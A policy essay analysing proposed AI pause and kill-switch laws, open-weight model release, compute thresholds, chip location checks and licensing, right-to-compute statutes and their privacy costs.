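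Wiener narrowed the final text so that a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down any models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Copies on other people's computers no longer counted. The argument continued in August 2024, when the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the kill switch would devastate open-source developers, who would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete.

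By then, another part of the bill was a bigger problem for open developers. It required them to take reasonable care that neither their models nor any derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If someone else fine-tuned a model with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the original developer remained responsible for the result. To publish the weights safely, the developer would have needed good reason to think that its safeguards would survive attempts to remove them, or that the model was harmless without safeguards. A cautious company might have kept its weights private for that reason alone.

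Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no court had to decide how much care was reasonable. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* reports one of his objections, that the bill did not protect against risks from small developers. His November 2026 recommendations would address this by setting baseline standards for all AI developers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

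### Who the current proposals would cover

The proposals now under discussion differ widely in whom they cover. The table assumes that each becomes law as drafted.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 27 | Draft international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier company | Covered if it earns at least $500 million a year from large systems it hosts | Covered if it spends over $1 billion a year on frontier research and has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP; existing models stay in use |
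| Chinese open-weight developer | Covered only if it also sells hosted access on that scale; hard to enforce abroad | Same tests as for a closed company; hard to enforce abroad | Same limits if China joins; chip embargo if it does not |
| US open-weight developer | Outside if it only publishes weights; covered if it also sells hosted access on that scale | Same tests as for a closed company | Same limits; weights already published stay in use |
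| Company hosting other people's open models | Covered if it earns $500 million a year from large ones | Outside, unless it also develops frontier models | May host existing models; more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored site |
| University | Exempt if the use is only academic or non-commercial | Outside at ordinary university budgets | Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval; no new training above 10²⁴ |

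The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act applies the shutdown duty only to a company that runs a large system and offers it through a programming interface, a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". A laboratory that only publishes weights neither runs a system for the public nor offers one through an interface or hosted service. The government could argue that a download is a similar mechanism, but that argument looks weak because in both named examples the provider controls the computers that run the system.

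The bill could affect a company that publishes a model and also sells hosted access to it, despite Representative Lieu's assurance that open-weight models would not be affected. If the hosted business earns enough, the company must be able to "shut down such technology". It can shut down the service on its own servers, but not every downloaded copy of the model. If the technology includes those copies, the company could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is more than the revenue that brought it under the law. The bill describes the technology as being "of" the covered company, but this does not settle whether downloaded copies count, because a company can own a model without controlling every copy.

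The exemption applies to those who offer a system for personal, academic or non-commercial use "only". Many open licences allow commercial use, so giving the weights away does not by itself qualify a company.

The bill can cover a company that hosts a model it did not build. A cloud provider that earned $500 million a year from a large Chinese model would have to be able to stop that model on its own servers. This is sensible because the provider can comply, and an order to it would reach many of the open model's users without affecting anyone's right to publish weights.

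The bill's treatment of open models could change after it passed. When the cybersecurity agency CISA updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, it must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The text does not specify whether open release should count for or against a developer. CISA could therefore exempt open models, or it could drop the hosting condition and require every developer of a large model to keep a working shutdown, which would in practice ban publishing the weights. Congress could prevent such a ban by adopting the final wording of SB 1047 and limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the company controls.

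SB 27, the California bill to slow frontier research, does not require shutdowns and regulates developers' internal work. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill's targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories, so it would cover few open-weight developers at first. According to the summary by Lifland and colleagues, a covered company may do only a few things with a new model during the bill's waiting period, including serving customers. The summary does not mention publishing weights. If serving customers includes offering a download, a company could publish the weights on the first day. Otherwise, the waiting period would also delay open release.

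The cap on research compute could be harder on an open developer than on a closed one. Suppose each company can use at most 50% of its chips for research, and two companies have 100,000 chips each. The closed company uses 50,000 to serve customers and the rest for research. The open company's users mostly run the model on their own hardware, so it needs only 10,000 chips to serve the other users. It can use 50,000 for research, but has to rent out the remaining 40,000 or leave them idle. The state could correct for this when it sets the percentage.

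A companion bill, AB 1, comes closer to regulating release. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would require developers of frontier models to assess the risk of catastrophe before they release a model or use it internally. Mowshowitz puts the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. State officials could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident. If the assessment was wrong, an order could correct the mistake for a hosted model, but the developer of a published model can no longer prevent harm after release.

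The draft international agreement would restrict training whether or not the developer planned to publish the model. Its monitoring would start above 16 H100-equivalents, about the number needed to run the largest open models, so many of those models would run without inspection. That is acceptable only if the existing models are safe enough for anyone to have. If one of them proved dangerous to run, governments would have to control installations as small as two servers worldwide.

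### The case for publishing weights

Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led a campaign against restrictions in July 2026. The campaign's central document is an open letter of 24 July on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August.

The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems. Start-ups, universities and hospitals can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier-model prices for routine work. They can keep their data on their own machines and don't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the product. Competition among many developers lowers costs and keeps the gains from going to a few companies.

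The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of what they publish, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also think closed models are less safe than they look, because outsiders cannot examine them and because a few closed models are "single points of failure". They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

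The June suspension supports the point about single points of failure. When the government acted against Claude Fable 5, every customer lost access the same evening. A hospital running an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected, but the government would also have been unable to stop that model if it had been dangerous.

The argument about demonstrated harms is weaker. It works for hosted models, where officials can wait for evidence and then intervene. With published weights, the evidence may arrive only after the developer can no longer act on it. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), written by 18 experts from companies, universities and civil society, found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have.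 That was a fair judgement in July 2024, but today's models can find and exploit software flaws that went unnoticed for decades.

Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not sign at first, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google have since signed, which makes it harder to believe that they were seeking one, though signing did not commit them to publish anything.

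### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei feared that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, and that people might use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

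The company's record on SB 1047 is consistent with that. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and by then the shutdown duty no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control. A critic could reply that a company doesn't need to ask for a ban if it supports rules that make open release too risky, and that SB 1047 might have had that effect on the largest models by holding developers responsible for derivatives. Anthropic may have supported rules that fewer open developers could satisfy without ever seeking a ban.

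Anthropic and the signatories disagree more directly about distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. The letter defends it as a normal technique and asks policymakers to address unlawful copying with narrow laws. Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". The dispute affects any shutdown power because distillation can move abilities from a model the government can switch off, such as Claude, to an open model it cannot.

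### Restrictions on Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models could also face different restrictions. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that by late July 2026, nearly 200 American start-ups were urging Washington not to ban them, warning that broad restrictions could raise costs and reduce competition. A narrower rule might keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure but leave other companies free to use them.

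Neither measure would be a pause mechanism. Both would apply because of where a model comes from, so they would not be triggered by an incident or end once a problem was fixed, and they would not restrict an equally capable American model. Moonshot could continue training, and most of the world could continue using Kimi.

But the narrower rule uses a method that a pause on open models would need. A government that cannot make a developer recall its weights can still ban contractors, banks or power companies from running them, and can check whether they comply. Such a ban would work reasonably well on firms that have auditors and something to lose, but would do much less to stop an attacker. It is therefore better suited to a model that leaks its users' data than to one that helps people build weapons.

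### Compulsory openness and staged release

In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a law that would require open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Models for internal use and research would be exempt. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it went on sale, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Gold expects the leading companies to shape any more complicated rule to their own advantage, and thinks his would slow them down and leave no loopholes.

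The law would probably reduce spending on new models, since rivals could sell access to each one as soon as it appeared. It would also end the government's ability to suspend any public model, and would give Chinese laboratories every American release on the first day. Companies could avoid the law, however. Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, and it is unclear whether that would count as offering it to the public. A company might also keep its best model for its own researchers, a use that supporters of pacing fear and that Gold's exemption would encourage.

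Staged release is a more promising compromise. The developer first hosts the model, perhaps for selected users, and publishes the weights later if nothing serious has gone wrong. Bateman and colleagues call this "precautionary friction" and would reserve it for models whose abilities could outpace the available safeguards. Özcan and colleagues similarly want a model's openness to depend on how safe it has been shown to be.

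During the hosted stage, a shutdown order would work as well as against a closed model. The stage would be a poor test if evaluators only watched ordinary customers, because the danger of open weights comes largely from people who modify them. Evaluators would also need to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, remove its safeguards, and measure what it can do without them. If the modified model could give serious help with a biological weapon, more months of safe use in the hosted stage would not justify publishing the weights.

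The harm done by a delay depends on what others have already published. The best open model was about three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure in early December, so a six-month wait for every American release could leave Chinese models as the best ones available to download. Bateman and colleagues suggest judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of what is already available. A regulator could apply the wait only to models that are clearly more capable, in some dangerous respect, than any whose weights are already public. Most American developers could then publish immediately, while the first company to cross a new threshold, whose release would matter most, would have to wait. The weakness of this rule is that a Chinese release could exempt every equally capable model from the wait, even if nobody should have published a model that dangerous.

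### The size at which publishing would stop

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. At $2 an hour for an H100 working at 40% of its capacity, that much compute costs roughly $6 million and $7 million respectively.

The draft international agreement would stop developers from training either model today, because both took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It is the only one of these proposals that would clearly prevent new open models of that size, and it would prevent closed ones too. Developers could still train smaller models with approval, and those models would become more capable as methods improved, unless the agreement's restrictions on research worked.

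The Sanders and Casar bill would have paused work above 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. Cappelletti reports that after the pause, developers would have needed federal approval before deploying an advanced system. A federal department could revoke its approval of a hosted model but could not recall published weights, so if it were careful it would probably approve open releases rarely. Open release above 10²⁵ FLOP might then end without a formal ban.

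As written, the AI Kill Switch Act would not bar open release, except perhaps for a company that also runs a large hosted business on the same model. If CISA extended the shutdown duty to everyone who publishes weights, the Act would effectively ban open release of models trained with at least $100 million of compute. On the same price assumptions, that is roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 times the training compute of gpt-oss-120B. SB 27 would not permanently ban release at any size, though it might make the largest developers wait.

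Training compute will become a weaker guide to a model's abilities each year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold annually, a developer could match today's 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and publish it without coming near the Kill Switch Act's threshold. A rule aimed at dangerous open models would therefore have to be based on tests of what a model can do with its safeguards removed, run before the weights are public.

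## Whether ordinary access to computing power would be restricted

Most people who depend on AI computing power will never train a large model. They use models that companies host, or they own or rent a few chips for their own work. A pause could restrict one kind of access without affecting the other.

### Using AI models

A halt on training leaves existing models running, so users lose only the better models that would have come next, whereas a shutdown order takes away a model they already use.

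A rule that companies use most of their compute to serve customers would improve access. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them for customers, a 70% minimum would raise that to 70,000, an increase of 75%. The company would have to find uses for the extra chips, so it would probably cut prices, relax its usage limits or let models run for longer on hard questions. The benefit might shrink later, because a company that can use at most 30% of its new chips for its own research has less reason to buy them.

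Under a moratorium on new data centres, existing models would stay on sale, but more and more people would share the same machines, and prices would probably rise.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models cut off Americans because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that expects a similar order has a reason to ask every user for proof of citizenship, even if no law requires it.

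### Owning or renting chips

Proposals that affect chips range from rules for a handful of companies to chips that stop working without permission.

| Measure | Who has proposed it | Status in early December 2026 | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size tests | Lieu and Moran in Congress; Becker in California | Bills | A few of the largest developers |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | The Commerce Department in 2024; Al Ramiah and colleagues | No general duty; a November rule restricts service to Chinese companies | People who rent chips, especially from abroad |
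| Registration of chip clusters | Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty that no government has adopted | Universities and companies with their own servers |
| Location checks on chips | Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga | Part of the House's defence bill | Foreign buyers of data-centre chips |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal only | Anyone who relies on such a chip |

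Thresholds based on spending would exempt ordinary users. A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each spends about $17.5 million, far below the thresholds of $100 million of computing power in the AI Kill Switch Act and $1 billion of research spending in SB 27. But in that year the same chips could do a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to fall under the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. A limit based only on compute can therefore apply to much smaller companies than a spending threshold would.

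Identity checks would affect more people. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. The rule had not been finalized when the Biden administration ended a year later. It would have affected Americans too, because providers would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign.

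Restrictions on renting computing power are under discussion again because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said a US defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Providers could hardly comply with such a rule without knowing who their customers are.

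The number of ordinary customers affected by a check depends on the threshold that triggers it. At $2 an hour for an H100 working at 40% of its capacity, 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 and 10²⁴ about $1.4 million. Many university projects spend $14,000 on computing, but few spend $1.4 million. Customers could avoid a spending threshold by opening several accounts, but a large training run needs chips on a fast shared network. Providers could therefore count connected chips instead of dollars, which would also exempt someone who runs a single chip for years.

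### The line at 16 chips

The draft international agreement would require governments to declare any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues think individuals very rarely own that many. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has roughly a third of an H100's computing capacity, so a hobbyist would need about 48 of them in one place to exceed the limit.

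Institutions cross the threshold much more easily. The draft's examples include one of Nvidia's 72-chip server cabinets, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, and every supercomputer. Weather-forecasting supercomputers would therefore count, as would the cluster of 300 H100s that Princeton University announced in 2024. Three professors with one eight-chip H100 server each would also cross the threshold if they worked in the same building, even if they never connected the machines. Many start-ups rent their chips, so the cloud company would do the paperwork, but inspectors would still check what the chips were being used for.

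Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too great a burden, since cloud customers already work that way. But some organisations buy their own servers to keep their data on site. For example, a hospital could run the largest open-weight models on two eight-chip H100 servers without declaring anything, but if it bought a third as a backup,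 it might have to move all three to a bigger site.

The threshold is 16 H100s because that many can do 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows without a report, in about a week but would need years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁴ would take two years, assuming eight-bit arithmetic and half the chips' capacity. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of capacity, it would take the five years given earlier. A patient violator could wait two years, and the draft acknowledges that the threshold might have to fall to eight.

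The threshold might have to fall much further as training methods improve. The table shows when it would reach a single chip if regulators lowered it in step with the compute needed for training.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Line reaches one H100 | Line reaches one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold, if a research ban works well | 12 years | 17 years |
| Threefold | 2½ years | 3½ years |
| Tenfold | 14 months | 20 months |

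The shorter times are probably too pessimistic, as they were for a limit on training compute. But Scher and colleagues warn that at a threefold yearly fall, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Avoiding the need for such monitoring is one of their main reasons for limiting what some thousands of specialists may research. If the research limits failed, governments would have to choose between monitoring home computers and accepting that the training limit no longer worked.

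As chips get cheaper, even a fixed threshold would start to cover ordinary owners. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $125,000 in 2030 and $31,000 in 2035, within reach of a small business or a keen hobbyist. Regulators would need to raise the threshold over time to keep exempting these owners, but better training methods would give them a reason to lower it.

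The technical body's director-general could also lower the threshold in an emergency, just as they could lower the training limits. Someone with ten chips might then have to declare them at very short notice. The 120 days run from the start of the agreement, so a lower threshold would need its own grace period.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, which Cotton and Huizenga introduced in May 2025, is much closer to becoming law. It aims to stop chip smuggling to China, not to pause AI. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes it, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

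*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, June 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require some way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to a prohibited destination. Acceptable methods would include audits where the chips are installed, statements from a trusted company that it can account for all the chips, and location checks by "ping".

In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing without revealing the chip's exact location.

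The June text would change very little for American users. It does not direct the department to regulate chips inside the United States or chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, or to make companies change their hardware for location checks. A foreign university that bought data-centre chips might have to accept an audit or a location ping. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. That record would help enforcers locate chips abroad during a later international halt, but it would not help them enforce a halt inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

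The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the claim rests on Foster's account.

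Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could make American chips and the systems that run on them less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

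The June text is weaker than that, because it does not forbid the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. It provides only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require one. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "may not require". The opponents' warning is also too broad, because an audit adds no software to a chip. A ping requires some code and a secret key, either of which could have flaws, but a chip can answer a ping without giving anyone the power to switch it off.

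### Chips that need a licence to run

Al Ramiah and colleagues would include that power in their Compute Pause Button. In one possible design, each chip needs a digitally signed licence, which its owner regularly renews with a licensing body. The chip checks the signature and stops working if the licence has expired. With 30-day licences, a government could halt every licensed chip within 30 days by refusing renewals, without sending inspectors.

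A simple licence of this kind applies equally to training a model and running one. A hospital's chips would stop along with a frontier laboratory's unless somebody kept renewing the hospital's licence, so the licensing body would decide whose chips could keep running during a pause. If its systems failed for long enough, chips across a country could stop even with no pause in force. Older chips would keep running without a licence, so most of the burden would fall on the owners of new ones.

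This design gives critics of a pause the most reason to worry, but it is also the furthest from being used, and Huizenga's text does not direct anyone to require hardware off-switches. Governments could also require licences only for large data-centre chips. Home users would then keep full control of their own machines, but they could still lose online services that run on licensed chips.

### Right-to-compute laws

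Some legislators want to rule out such controls in advance. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution that year.

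The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The definition includes hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so the Act covers using a hosted model as well as owning a chip.

A restriction that infringes on the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, and the state must have no less restrictive way to protect that interest. This standard closely resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights.

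If Montana copied SB 27, it could reasonably defend the law. Preventing a catastrophe is presumably a compelling interest, and the bill covers only a few very large companies. But the state would have difficulty proving that a cap on their research is necessary when experts disagree about the danger. A register of every gaming card in Montana would almost certainly fail, because a higher threshold would restrict far fewer people.

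Even within Montana, the Act has two weaknesses. It protects only lawful purposes, so officials could argue that it stops protecting a training run as soon as another law bans that run. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the Act with little effect. A later legislature could also repeal the Act or write an exception into a new law. Challengers would then have to rely on the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression, which the Act cites as the basis for the right it protects.

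In Montana, State Senator Daniel Zolnikov's bill originally combined a right to compute with a requirement that critical infrastructure controlled by AI have a way to be shut down. The legislature replaced the shutdown requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy.

The Act could not block a federal pause. It restricts only state and local government, and one section provides that it does not override federal law. Even a state law written to block a federal pause would fail, because valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. A state could at most refuse to help. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress could not make local police carry out background checks on handgun buyers, and the same principle would let Montana refuse to have its officers search for unregistered chips. But federal officials could deal directly with chip sellers and cloud companies.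 A challenge under the US Constitution, for example on free speech grounds, would have a better chance of stopping a federal pause.

### What the checks would reveal

The privacy objection is that governments would use a pause to learn who has computing power, where it is and what people do with it. Checks on identity and location create records of the owners, and checks on training can be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the training data shown to inspectors under the draft agreement might include the health and banking records of people with no connection to AI. The draft would require officials to log their access and would bar inspectors from taking data away.

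Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse central chip facilities and the tracking of researchers. They answer that superintelligence could give a few people far more power than any inspector would have. That is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that it is coming soon is being asked to accept surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arrive, and will want stronger limits on that surveillance.

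Some designs, such as slow connections between groups of chips or automated code review, would reveal much less about a user's work. Nobody has yet made them reliable enough for use between hostile states, but a good one might let an inspector confirm that a company is not training a large model, without revealing which drugs the company is designing.

But they would not hide the owner. If a newspaper or an opposition party rents 500 chips, a government that keeps a register knows this even if it never sees any code. Strict rules on who may search the register would help, as would deleting old entries, but the most dependable protection is to leave small owners off it.

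A threshold that exempts ordinary users can come to cover them if it stays fixed. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that dates from the early 1970s. Congress and regulators never raised it for inflation, so it now applies to sums worth a fraction of what they were then. Falling chip prices would push ordinary users above a fixed compute threshold in the same way, but much faster.

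Governments would not need a register of small owners of computing hardware to pause known frontier companies for a few weeks, but they would need one to stop people from assembling hidden clusters during a halt of many years.
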